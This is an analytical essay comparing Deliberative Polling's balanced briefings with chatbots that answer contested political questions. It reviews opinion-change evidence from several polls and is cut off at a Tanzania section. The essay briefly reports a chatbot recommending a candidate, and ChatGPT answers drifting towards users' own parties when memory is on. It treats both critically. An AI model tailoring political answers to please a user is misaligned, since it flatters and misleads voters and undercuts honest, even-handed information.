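# Deliberative Polling's balanced briefings as a precedent for even-handed chatbots on contested political questions

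## How a Deliberative Poll uses balanced briefings, and why chatbots are compared with it

A Deliberative Poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they study an issue. Between the two surveys, participants read a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal, discuss it in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. The political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, first described the method in 1988. Organisers had run 160 of these polls around the world before a recent one in Pennsylvania (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025).

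People now put political questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build them have to decide how the chatbots should answer questions on which citizens disagree. One proposal is that they should be even-handed, which means giving each main side a fair and strong case, stating settled facts as facts, and recommending no side. The balanced briefing looks like a precedent because for three decades researchers have given ordinary people two-sided texts on contested proposals and recorded whether and how their opinions changed.

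### The problem the method answers

Most people know little about most public issues, and understandably so. One vote among millions almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends several evenings learning about pension reform gains almost nothing from it. Economists call this rational ignorance, an idea they usually trace to Anthony Downs's work in the 1950s.

A pollster who asks about pension reform will still get answers. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005), Fishkin and Robert Luskin point out that the typical respondent has barely thought about the question before the interviewer raises it. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "nonattitudes" in 1964. The polling pioneer George Gallup had hoped for something better, writing in 1939 that newspapers, radio and polls had together in effect created a national town meeting. Random sampling delivered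 half of that by giving everyone an equal chance of being heard, but it did not make people think about the question first. Fishkin and Luskin also note that people discuss politics mainly with others who already share their views.

A Deliberative Poll tries to help a few hundred people learn about an issue and weigh the arguments on it over a weekend, since nobody can do this for a whole country. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* page, the aim is to learn what people would think if they could weigh the options "under good conditions". The views participants hold afterwards are an estimate of the public's considered opinion. They do not forecast how the public will vote, because the public has had no such weekend.

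### The procedure

Interviewers ask a random sample of people for their opinions before inviting them to take part. The sample is random because a group of volunteers with strong views would not represent the public. Not everyone accepts the invitation, so the researchers also compare those who attend with those who don't.

Those who accept the invitation receive the briefing, typically several weeks before the event. Fishkin and Luskin treat these weeks as part of the intervention. People who know they will appear at a visible and usually televised gathering start to follow the news on the topic, talk about it at dinner and sometimes look things up. But they mostly talk with friends and use sources they already agree with, and the weekend event is meant to correct for this.

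At the event, organisers assign participants to small groups at random, so nobody can choose to sit with allies. A trained, neutral moderator encourages shy participants to speak, restrains talkative ones, and makes sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. Participants read the briefing at home beforehand, and it also serves as the agenda for the discussion. Each group also drafts questions for a panel of policy experts and politicians. Most of these questions concern what a policy would cost or what people would have to give up for it. The answers are disputed, so the panel has to include people who disagree.

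Everyone then fills in the questionnaire again, in private. The groups take no vote and issue no joint statement. Participants do not have to defend their answers to the others, and those whose views did not change over the weekend can record that without embarrassment.

*Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) describes a version with three questionnaires, given at the first interview, on arrival, and at the end. The change from the first to the third measures the effect of everything in between, including the weeks at home, while the change from the second to the third measures only the effect of the weekend. Neither comparison isolates the briefing, because people read it during the same weeks in which they talk to their families and follow the news, then discuss its arguments in their groups. Many polls also survey a control group that does not deliberate, in case an outside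 event has shifted everyone's opinions. In Pennsylvania, 175 voters deliberated and another 502 only answered the questionnaires.

### What a balanced briefing contains

Briefings vary in length. The one for America in One Room, a national Deliberative Poll in Dallas in 2019, ran to 60 pages, according to the *America in One Room* page of Helena, the organisation that convened it. All briefings give arguments for and against each proposal, and all are vetted. Typically, an advisory board of people with a stake in the issue checks the draft for balance and accuracy before any participant sees it. Interested parties are useful as checkers because an opponent of a proposal has every reason to notice if the draft states the case against it weakly. No single adviser has to be neutral, as long as the board is mixed.

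The University of Houston's Hobby School of Public Affairs published a briefing of this kind for a 2019 poll on immigration. According to the school's *Greater Houston Deliberates*, expert advisers from across the political spectrum worked on the proposals. One proposal would require every private business to use E-Verify, a government system that certifies whether a person may legally work in the United States. The briefing gives four arguments for this proposal and four against it.

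The argument in favour is that employers could make sure they hire only citizens and immigrants with the right visas. The system could help catch people who are in the country illegally and looking for work. It would reduce the number of illegal workers who take jobs from citizens and legal immigrants, and encourage undocumented workers with honest motives to seek permits.

One argument against the mandate is that it could hurt migrants, including Hispanic workers, whose labour and taxes benefit the economy. Another is that more employers would pay in cash, and the state would lose the tax on those wages. A third is that the system is "only 50 percent effective", because matching names and Social Security numbers can reveal only so much. The last is that, unless the rule applied only to future hiring, it would push millions of people out of their jobs and into an underground economy.

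The briefing does not always give both sides the same number of arguments. E-Verify gets four each way, but a proposal on referring suspected immigration violators to the federal authorities gets three for and two against. The text, though vetted, is also rough in places. The 50 percent figure has no source. One argument against E-Verify refers to "a time of record unemployment", while an argument for more work visas, on the next page, refers to record low unemployment. The second is right for 2019, and the first is probably a slip that the advisers missed.

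A less visible limit is the choice of which proposals to include. Fishkin and Luskin describe the contents as the major arguments on proposals "prominent in elite-level discussions". A briefing may therefore leave out a policy that no prominent politician or expert favours, however fairly it treats the rest.

### Why chatbots raise the same question

About half of US adults use chatbots, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Roughly four in ten adults use them to search for information, and 13% get news from them. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so a voter who never opens a chatbot may still be reading AI-written text.

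Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics depend on what the pollster asks. For US adults and election information, the 2026 estimates range from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October, presented by Van Green (2026) in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. It counts people who said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites both figures and attributes the gap to how the question is asked.

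Other polls asked different questions. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics in general, so at most 44% sometimes do. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, reports that 15% of registered voters polled in May by the firm Change Research said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In Britain, one in five adults said they had used a chatbot or AI search for information on the 2026 elections there, according to the newsletter anchorchange.

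What these users want is at least as relevant as their number. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, within that 8%, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. The last group is only about 3% of all adults, but its use of chatbots comes closest to asking for a recommendation.

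Chatbots respond to such requests in different ways. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes the hours that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it should not say how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in a mayoral primary who wanted to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, and not for Nithya Raman. The voter had already set the goal, so her question was partly about tactics, but Claude still recommended a candidate, which a Deliberative Poll briefing would not do.

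### Questions of value and questions of fact

Even-handedness would be a bad rule if it applied to everything people argue about. The dispute over E-Verify, for example, mixes several kinds of question. How often the system clears someone who has no right to work is a factual question that auditors can answer by measurement. Whether a mandate would lead employers to pay in cash is also a question about the world, but answering it requires a forecast, and competent economists could disagree. Whether a country should accept harm to long-settled workers to protect jobs for citizens is a question of value that measurement can't settle.

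Fishkin and Luskin draw part of this distinction themselves. They write that the arguments in a briefing rest on both empirical premises that are open to debate and plainer factual information that is not. A briefing should therefore give both sides on the values and forecasts, and simply state the plainer facts. A text, including a chatbot's answer, is falsely balanced if it presents two sides as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one.

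Separating fact from value is harder than the rule suggests, because people also disagree about which facts are settled. The Houston briefing includes a proposal to deny undocumented students state financial aid. One column contains the claim that many undocumented immigrants do not pay into the tax system, and the other contains the claim that most of them pay some form of tax. Both claims could be true, and the actual shares would have helped the reader more than either. A board that includes both camps can at least argue over such a passage before it is printed, whereas a chatbot has to separate fact from value in every answer, usually within seconds and without a board to review it.

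### The argument from precedent

The case for treating the briefing as a model for chatbots can be put in three steps:

1. When a balanced briefing changes a person's opinion, it does so legitimately.
2. An even-handed chatbot is like a balanced briefing in the ways that matter for legitimacy.
3. So when an even-handed chatbot changes a person's opinion, it does so legitimately too.

"Legitimately" roughly means by giving people reasons they can weigh for themselves rather than manipulating them, though philosophers dispute where the line between the two falls. The conclusion would answer an objection to even-handed chatbots, but it would not show that companies ought to build them. Showing that would also require an argument that a chatbot that takes sides does something worse.

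The problem with the first premise is that a Deliberative Poll always pairs the briefing with discussion. Fishkin, as quoted in Colorado Politics (2026), holds that people who deliberate "do not just acquire information" but weigh competing arguments and reach a judgment on them. The briefing supplies arguments, but Fishkin and Luskin define deliberation as weighing *through discussion*. A critic can therefore accept that the whole weekend influences people legitimately but deny that the briefing would do so by itself. A defender can reply that the moderators take participants through the briefing's arguments, so that much of what they weigh was already in the text.

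The second premise depends on whether a briefing deserves respect for its content, meaning accurate claims and a fair case for each side, or for its procedure, in which opponents approve the text and anyone can inspect it. A chatbot's answer could have the same merit if content is what matters, but even a perfectly balanced answer falls short if the procedure is required. Fishkin and Luskin's criteria for good deliberation do not decide between the two. A text can meet some of them by being reasonably accurate, answering each argument with a counterargument, and giving attention to every widely held view. But the criteria also call for participants to listen with respect and judge arguments on their merits, whoever makes them, which no text can do for its readers.

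| Feature | Deliberative Poll | Even-handed chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on each side | Yes | Yes |
| Chance to ask questions | Yes, of a panel of opposing experts | Yes, at any hour, but of a single program |
| Opposing advisers who check the text | Yes, before participants see it | No |
| Public text, the same for all | Yes | No |
| Partners who disagree | Yes, by random assignment | No |
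| Time | Weeks with the briefing, then usually a weekend | As long as the user chooses |
| Confidentiality | Private final questionnaire | No other citizens watch, but the program can draw on what the user has revealed |

Every reader of a printed briefing gets the same text, but a chatbot's answers can vary with the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project measured this variation in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. It had 160 ChatGPT users send a set of political questions from their own accounts, first with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and then with it off. Two AI models rated the slant of each answer with the memory setting hidden. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. The shift is small, and the figures are preliminary.

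The lack of discussion partners who disagree may make this worse. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, so that "you leave more confident" without having learned much. In a Deliberative Poll, discussion with strangers who have read the same briefing and reached the opposite conclusion is meant to make that harder.

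A chatbot can help many more people become informed than a Deliberative Poll can. Rational ignorance arises because becoming informed takes effort. A Deliberative Poll overcomes this by recruiting a few hundred people and giving them a weekend of organised help, whereas a chatbot reduces the effort for anyone with a phone, including people no pollster will ever invite. The same reach makes mistakes more harmful. A slanted briefing misleads the participants in one poll and stays on file where critics can find it, but a slanted chatbot can repeat its error in thousands of private conversations, worded a little differently each time.

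## How opinions changed in Deliberative Polls

The argument from precedent starts from the claim that a balanced briefing changes opinions legitimately. Researchers have been collecting evidence relevant to that claim since the first Deliberative Poll, in Manchester in 1994. They have studied how much opinions change, in which direction, and whether learning has anything to do with it.

### Manchester, 1994

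For a Deliberative Poll on crime, interviewers questioned 869 people across Britain, and 301 of them came to Manchester for a weekend in April in return for £50 and a free hotel stay. They spent five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and politicians. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* what the participants learned and how their views changed.

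Participants answered eight true-or-false questions, four on the legal system and four on general politics, at the first interview and again at the end. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. But slightly fewer people knew at the end that British courts could not sentence a murderer to death. Scores on the general politics questions, such as one about the number of MPs, stayed flat. This is some evidence that the gains came from the material on crime, because people who had only got better at answering quizzes should have improved on both sets of questions.

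The questionnaire had 49 questions on policy and three on disputed matters of fact, such as whether prison hardens criminals. On 35 of these 52 questions, the average answer changed by a statistically significant amount, meaning more than chance would easily explain. Every significant shift on punishment was towards leniency. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for a suspect's right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. But large majorities still wanted the death penalty back and wanted life sentences to mean life.

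Many participants can change their answers while the average stays nearly the same. In the Manchester poll, average support for the death penalty was 3.80 before and 3.79 after, yet 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time. Some of this change is probably noise, since people who have barely thought about a question often answer it differently a few weeks later. The poll had no control group, so nobody can say how much.

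If participants changed their minds because they learned, those who learned most should have changed most. Luskin and colleagues could test this only roughly, using the number of facts each person got right at the end (out of seven, because they dropped a trick question). In four of five policy areas, people with a perfect score had moved 7% to 10% of the scale further in the direction of the general shift than those who scored zero. But a final score mixes what someone learned over the weekend with what they already knew, and attentive people may differ from inattentive ones in other ways. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence that learning drove the changes.

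### America in One Room, 2019

America in One Room was bigger and had a control group. In September 2019, 526 registered voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend, while another 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires without getting the briefing or joining a discussion. Both groups rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

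Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, focus on 26 proposals that they class as extremely polarised. For a proposal to qualify, at least 15% of each party's supporters had to choose the most extreme answer before the weekend, with the two parties at opposite ends of the scale. In each party, a majority of the supporters who took a side also had to be on the same side as its most extreme supporters.

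After the weekend, the party averages were closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The control group hardly moved. The table gives average support on six of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Partisan gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
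| Keep DACA, which protects people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn ("baby bonds") | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Tax the wealth of the richest every year | 8.16, 7.33 | 3.83, 3.91 | 4.33, 3.42 |
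| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |

Over a single weekend, many supporters of both parties gave up positions that most of their side had favoured. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for baby bonds fell from 62% to 21%.

The researchers distinguish one-sided from two-sided depolarisation. In the everyday sense, depolarisation is one-sided if only one party's supporters move towards the other side, and two-sided if both do. The refugee question is one-sided by that standard. Democrats already opposed the cut and came to oppose it more, so the gap shrank only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. Depolarisation on baby bonds was also one-sided, but with the parties reversed. Democrats moved a long way towards the Republican position, while Republican support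 also fell, from 15% to 5%.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues nevertheless score both as two-sided, a label they apply whenever the gap between the averages shrinks significantly or both averages end up on the same side of the midpoint. The trade agreement is among the 19 because it meets the second condition; its gap did not shrink significantly. They reserve "one-sided" for cases such as a plan to enrol everyone in a more generous version of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Support for that plan fell among Democrats and did not rise among Republicans, and the gap narrowed too little to rule out chance.

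The everyday sense is more informative here, and in that sense nearly all the movement was one-sided. The two parties did not both make a statistically significant move towards each other on any of the 26 proposals. Of the 19 successes, 14 were mainly due to Republicans moving and five mainly to Democrats moving. After balanced material and discussion, one side moved towards the other on most questions rather than both compromising, and which side moved depended on the question.

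People who started at 0 or 10 also moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen without deliberation, because a person at 10 can only stay there or come down. The researchers therefore subtracted the movement of similar people in the control group, and all 26 changes remained significant.

### The follow-up a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed participants and the control group again in July 2020, in October 2020 and after the presidential election. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into one score, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July, participants had moved a long way back towards their original views, and the long-term effect had disappeared when they were compared with the control group. Their warmer feelings towards the other party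 had also faded.

Fishkin and colleagues expect participants' opinions to drift once they return to their usual friends and news sources. This does not trouble them, because they see a Deliberative Poll as a consultation, meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of the poll as a way of measuring considered opinion, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that balanced information will make a lasting difference to what voters believe. The drift would matter less for someone who consults a chatbot the night before voting.

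The people who had been to Dallas differed surprisingly from the control group in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among them and by 3.8 points in the control group. That difference is as large as if 12 in every 100 voters had switched from Trump to Biden. Answers collected after the election showed a similar pattern.

The researchers' explanation is a "civic awakening". Compared with the control group, participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their own opinions worth listening to, and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress. These changes can explain why participants would be keener to vote, but they do not by themselves favour either candidate. The researchers attribute the choice of candidate mainly to the leftward movement in Dallas. They estimate that this movement raised the chance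 of intending to vote for Biden by about six percentage points among people who started with scores between 3 and 5, and by about two points overall, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The make-up of the two groups stayed stable across surveys, so dropout cannot account for the gap. Participants and controls with similar policy views also judged the government's handling of the pandemic similarly. The researchers then used the control group to build a statistical model of voting, based on initial opinions of Trump and Biden and other factors, and applied it to the participants. It predicted most of their votes well but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started between 3 and 5, especially between 4 and 5.

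Fishkin and colleagues note that the effect could easily favour the other party in a different election. But the organisers had worked hard to balance the process, and it was still followed by a large difference in support for one candidate. A company that promised its even-handed chatbot would not change vote shares would be promising something the organisers did not achieve with this Deliberative Poll.

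### An online poll with an automated moderator

Flying hundreds of people to a hotel is expensive, so the organisers tried the method online. In August and September 2021, 962 people took part in a Deliberative Poll on climate and energy, meeting by video in 104 small groups, while a control group of 661 answered only the questionnaires. A program developed at Stanford moderated the discussions. It kept a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who had said nothing, and stepped in when someone used uncivil language. It left some decisions to the group, for example by asking participants whether they had covered the arguments for and against a proposal.

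Opinions shifted significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many of them, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Some opinions moved the other way, with Democrats becoming more favourable to a new generation of nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

Participants also answered factual questions about climate change. Agreement with the factual statements rose most among those who had been most opposed to climate action. The more a person's factual beliefs changed, the more their policy views tended to change. If the new beliefs are accurate, this kind of opinion change is the easiest to defend, because people were correcting a mistake.

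This poll is weak evidence about chatbots that discuss politics, because its software only moderated the meeting. The program kept time and called on quiet participants, a much smaller job than that of the nine people in the group, who supplied the disagreement.

### Why immigration views moved mostly one way

In Dallas, Republicans became more sympathetic to immigrants on all five polarised immigration proposals, and Democrats did so on four of them. The largest shift was on requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return legally. Republican support for this fell from 79% to 40%. Participants may have learned things that weakened the case for strict policies. But the briefing could also have been tilted, or the people in the room could have influenced them in ways that had little to do with the strength of the arguments.

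The briefing probably did not lean left throughout, because participants moved to the right on economic policy, a shift that Fishkin and colleagues list among the largest of the weekend. The immigration chapter alone could still have leaned left. Opposing advisers had vetted the text, but advisers can miss things, as they did in Houston. Testing for a tilt would require giving different versions of a briefing to different people, and everyone in Dallas got the same one.

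It is more plausible that participants influenced one another. The sample contained only registered voters and so no undocumented immigrants, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. Each participant spent the weekend in the same group of about 13. Hearing what a deportation would do to someone's family is a way of learning about a policy's harms, so this influence is not obviously a distortion. But some harms are easier to tell stories about than others. If immigration slightly lowers a worker's wages, the worker usually can't know it and so has no comparable story to tell the group.

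According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), the support that people voice for a proposal during deliberation strongly predicts how their group's opinion will shift. The prediction is stronger when speakers justify their statements well, whereas the novelty of their arguments makes no such difference. This fits the idea that participants respond to well-reasoned arguments and not simply to what others favour. It is only a correlation, however, and people who justify their views well may also be more confident or fluent, which could itself persuade listeners.

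The direction of the immigration shift also fits a wider pattern. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, found that participants in a number of Deliberative Polls tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. The strongest shifts were on statements of fact. Their sample was small and left out questions on which opinion had not changed, so it probably overstates the pattern. The fall in Democratic support for baby bonds and a $15 minimum wage also goes against the pattern.

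People who already hold egalitarian views will read this pattern as a sign that informed people come to agree with them, and people who don't will suspect the organisers. The direction of the change does not show which reading is right. It would help to know whether the factual claims that participants came to accept were true, but the before-and-after averages on immigration do not show this. The averages are evidence against a briefing slanted to the left on every issue, but they do not show how much of the shift on immigration came from the briefing and how much from the discussion.

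### Group pressure and domination

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised a more general worry about group discussion, which he calls the "law of group polarisation". He argues that people who discuss an issue end up with a more extreme version of the view their group leaned towards at the start, because a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side and because its members adjust their views to fit in with one another. If this happened in Deliberative Polls, a participant's final opinion would depend heavily on which group they were placed in.

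*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, looked for such effects in 21 Deliberative Polls, with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gives 2,601 cases. The researchers put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three quantities for each case.

Homogenisation is the fall in the standard deviation of a group's opinions, *s*₁ − *s*₂, where *s*₁ is measured before the discussion and *s*₂ afterwards. Polarisation is the movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. It equals the later average minus the earlier one, *m*₂ − *m*₁, for a group that starts above the midpoint, and *m*₁ − *m*₂ for a group that starts below it. Domination is the movement of the group's average towards the initial position of its socially advantaged members. The researchers calculated it separately for men,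 the better educated, the better off, and people who were all three.

| Possible distortion | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size on the 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Strong group pressure should push the shares far above half and the averages well above zero. Only homogenisation occurred in more than half of the cases, and it was slight. In a group of 20, one person at each end moving a tenth of the scale inwards would produce more homogenisation than the average group showed. The average person moved by a fifth of the scale, so the small effect was not simply due to participants keeping their original opinions.

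Other studies found similar results. In Manchester, being in the group with the highest average initial opinion instead of the lowest shifted a participant's opinion by only about 4% of the scale. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* describes a field experiment on US fiscal policy in which organisers randomly assigned people to discussion groups. Participants persuaded one another, and the results were also inconsistent with Sunstein's law of group polarisation.

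Luskin and colleagues credit the design of the polls, particularly random assignment and the absence of votes and group decisions. Sunstein may well be right about ordinary political conversation, since it is not organised this way.

These measures would not detect a tilted briefing. If a briefing pushed every group to the left, groups that started on the right would move towards the middle and count as moderating, while groups that started on the left would move further left and count as polarising. Over many issues, the share of polarising cases could easily come out near half, as it did in the study. The study is therefore good evidence that small groups' own dynamics do not distort opinion much, but it does not show whether something all the groups shared, such as the briefing, distorted it.

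### Who attends and who does the research

In Manchester, the people who gave up a weekend to discuss policy differed significantly from the interviewees who stayed at home on only 14 of 102 questions. They knew somewhat more, leading by 7 to 11 percentage points on five of the eight factual questions. Luskin and colleagues concede that Deliberative Polls under-represent people with less education or little interest in the topic.

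Willingness to reconsider is the trait that matters most for opinion change. If open-minded people are more likely to accept the invitation, a Deliberative Poll will overstate how much the rest of the public would change its opinions. The follow-up to America in One Room reports that, before the event, participants and controls were about equally likely to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons and were thinking clearly. This is reassuring, but respect for opponents is only a rough measure of willingness to change one's mind.

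Much of this research also comes from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin invented Deliberative Polling and is an author of all the main studies in this section, from Manchester to *Deliberative Distortions?*. The name is a registered trademark, and fees from it have helped to fund his research centre. These ties are a reason to give extra weight to work by outsiders, but they don't make the results wrong. The data from America in One Room are public, so critics can check them.

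### What the surveys cannot show about the briefing

Control groups deal with the effects of outside events, and repeating a poll helps test whether one persuasive speaker or one unusual group produced the result. Between 1996 and the early 2000s, researchers ran eight regional polls in the United States on how electric utilities should meet future demand. The participants and most of the panellists were different each time, but Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report broadly the same results in all eight.

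Neither control groups nor repetition can separate the briefing's effect from that of the rest of the experience. The Manchester researchers acknowledged this, calling the whole experience "one grand, undifferentiated experimental treatment". The same before-and-after numbers would appear if the briefing had caused all of the change, or if it had caused none and people had responded only to one another. The briefing could even have moved opinion one way while the discussion moved it further the other way.

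For the comparison with chatbots, this is the most important gap in the evidence, because a chatbot's user has no other citizens to argue with. To fill it, researchers have to give some people the information without the organised discussion and compare them with people who get both, as they have done in New Haven and Tanzania.

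## Experiments that separate the briefing from the discussion

The before-and-after results are a useful precedent for chatbots only if some of the change comes from the briefing alone or from another part of the weekend that a chatbot can also provide.

Researchers tested this in New Haven in 2002, in Tanzania in 2015, and among the constituents of two US senators in 2017.

### New Haven, 2002

The New Haven poll brought together 133 people from the city and the surrounding Connecticut towns to discuss two local questions. One was whether the regional airport should expand its passenger flights, keep them as they were, or end them. The other was whether each town should keep all the property tax from new businesses or share some of it with its neighbours. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, describe how they built an experiment into the weekend:

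1. Interviewers phoned a random sample of 1,032 people and asked their opinions on both questions.
2. The organisers sent everyone who agreed to attend a balanced briefing on both questions.
3. On Saturday morning, eight of the 16 small groups discussed the airport and then questioned a panel about it. The other eight did the same for tax sharing. The researchers decided at random which groups did which.
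4. Everyone filled in the questionnaire again.
5. The groups swapped issues in the afternoon, returned to both on Sunday morning, and answered the questionnaire a last time.

The design is useful because of the questionnaire in the middle. By then everyone had received the briefing on both issues and spent the same weeks at home, but had discussed only one issue in the organised sessions. The people who started with the airport were therefore in effect an information-only group on tax sharing, and vice versa.

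Farrar and colleagues scored agreement with each option from 0 to 1 and subtracted one score from another, so a person's position could range from −1 to 1. On tax sharing, they compared local control with two milder forms of sharing, one voluntary and one encouraged by state incentives. The table shows how far each group's average moved.

| Issue and direction of movement | Group | First interview to midpoint | Midpoint to end |
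|---|---|---|---|
| Tax: from local control towards sharing | Tax first | 0.313 | 0.090 |
| Tax: from local control towards sharing | Airport first | −0.012 | 0.318 |
| Airport: from expanding flights towards ending them | Airport first | 0.168 | −0.004 |
| Airport: from expanding flights towards ending them | Tax first | 0.085 | −0.033 |

(One sentence in the working paper attaches the figures 0.313 and −0.012 to the wrong groups. The table in the same paper has them the right way round.)

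The airport-first group had the briefing for the same weeks as everyone else, but its average opinion on tax sharing did not change at first. After the group discussed tax sharing over the rest of the weekend, its average had moved about as far as the other group's had on Saturday morning. Participants as a whole began by leaning towards local control and ended up favouring sharing.

The airport result is harder to interpret. Both groups had moved away from expansion by the midpoint, and the group that had discussed the airport had moved about twice as far. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), and neither group moved much afterwards. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change came before the weekend. They think some of it may have come from reading the briefing alone, but suspect that much came from talking to friends, family and colleagues.

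That conclusion is much less certain than the one about tax sharing. Only the 68 people in the tax-first group show what the weeks at home did without any organised discussion of the airport. Their shift of 0.085 is small enough that it could be chance, and it had shrunk to 0.051 by the end of the weekend, when they had discussed the airport too. The briefing may have had a modest effect on airport opinions, or none. The groups are also too small to rule out a fairly large effect of discussion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between them at the midpoint runs from −0.11 to 0.27.

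### What the New Haven participants learned

Participants answered eight factual questions each time. The share of correct answers rose from 36.8% at the first interview to 55.3% at the midpoint and 59.1% at the end, so most of the learning came early. Some of it probably came from the briefing, because both groups improved on general facts about the region, such as whether New Haven's population had grown or shrunk. They gained 18 to 20 percentage points on these questions by the midpoint, whichever issue they had discussed.

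On the two questions about tax sharing, by contrast, the tax-first group went from 24% correct to 64% by the midpoint, while the airport-first group went only from 27% to 34%. One of these questions was whether state law allows towns to share property tax at all, which is hard to miss in a briefing on the subject. Two questions are a crude test, but the scores suggest that many people in the airport-first group had skimmed the section on tax sharing or forgotten it.

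The experiment is good evidence that *sending* people a briefing on an obscure tax question does not move their average opinion, but weaker evidence about what happens when people read one carefully. Someone who has just asked a chatbot about tax sharing is probably more likely to read the answer than someone who gets a document in the post.

Farrar and colleagues also looked for a subtler effect, which is whether people came to see the choice in the same terms. The four tax options run from local control, through voluntary and state-encouraged sharing, to compulsory sharing. A person's ranking is "single-peaked" on this line if they like options less the further these lie from their favourite on either side. Someone who puts local control first and compulsory sharing second breaks the pattern. The researchers calculated

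*S* = *m*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the size of the largest set of them whose rankings are all single-peaked on one common line. If *S* is 1, majority voting cannot go round in a circle, with one option beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first.

On tax sharing, *S* rose from 0.47 to 0.78 by the midpoint in the group that had discussed it, but only from 0.56 to 0.63 in the group that had not. The second group reached 0.84 after its own discussion. On the airport, *S* started high and changed little. *S* arguably comes closer to measuring considered opinion than a shift in the average does, because people can become clearer about a choice without moving towards either side. But a rise in *S* doesn't prove independent thought, because, as Farrar and colleagues acknowledge, people may simply adopt the ordering that political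 elites already use.

### How familiar the issue was

Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion mattered so much more for tax sharing than for airport expansion because tax sharing was the less familiar issue. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. At the first interview, participants answered 39% of the airport questions correctly and 25% of the tax ones.

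Opinions on a well-known issue have less room to change. A good public debate may already have given people roughly the opinions they would reach after a weekend of study, while a bad one may have left them too settled in a mistaken view for a weekend to shift them. A small change therefore does not show that the original opinions were well informed.

Some evidence from other polls supports the explanation. The published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) reports a correlation of −0.61 between what participants knew beforehand and how far average opinion moved across seven Deliberative Polls. That correlation is strong, but with only seven polls, chance alone would produce one at least as strong about one time in seven. America in One Room fits the explanation badly, since some of its largest shifts were on immigration, which nearly everyone in the United States must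 already have heard about by 2019. New Haven compared just two issues, which differ in many ways besides press coverage. Familiarity probably matters, but it is not a reliable way to predict how much a given briefing, or a given chatbot answer, will change opinions.

### Tanzania, 2015

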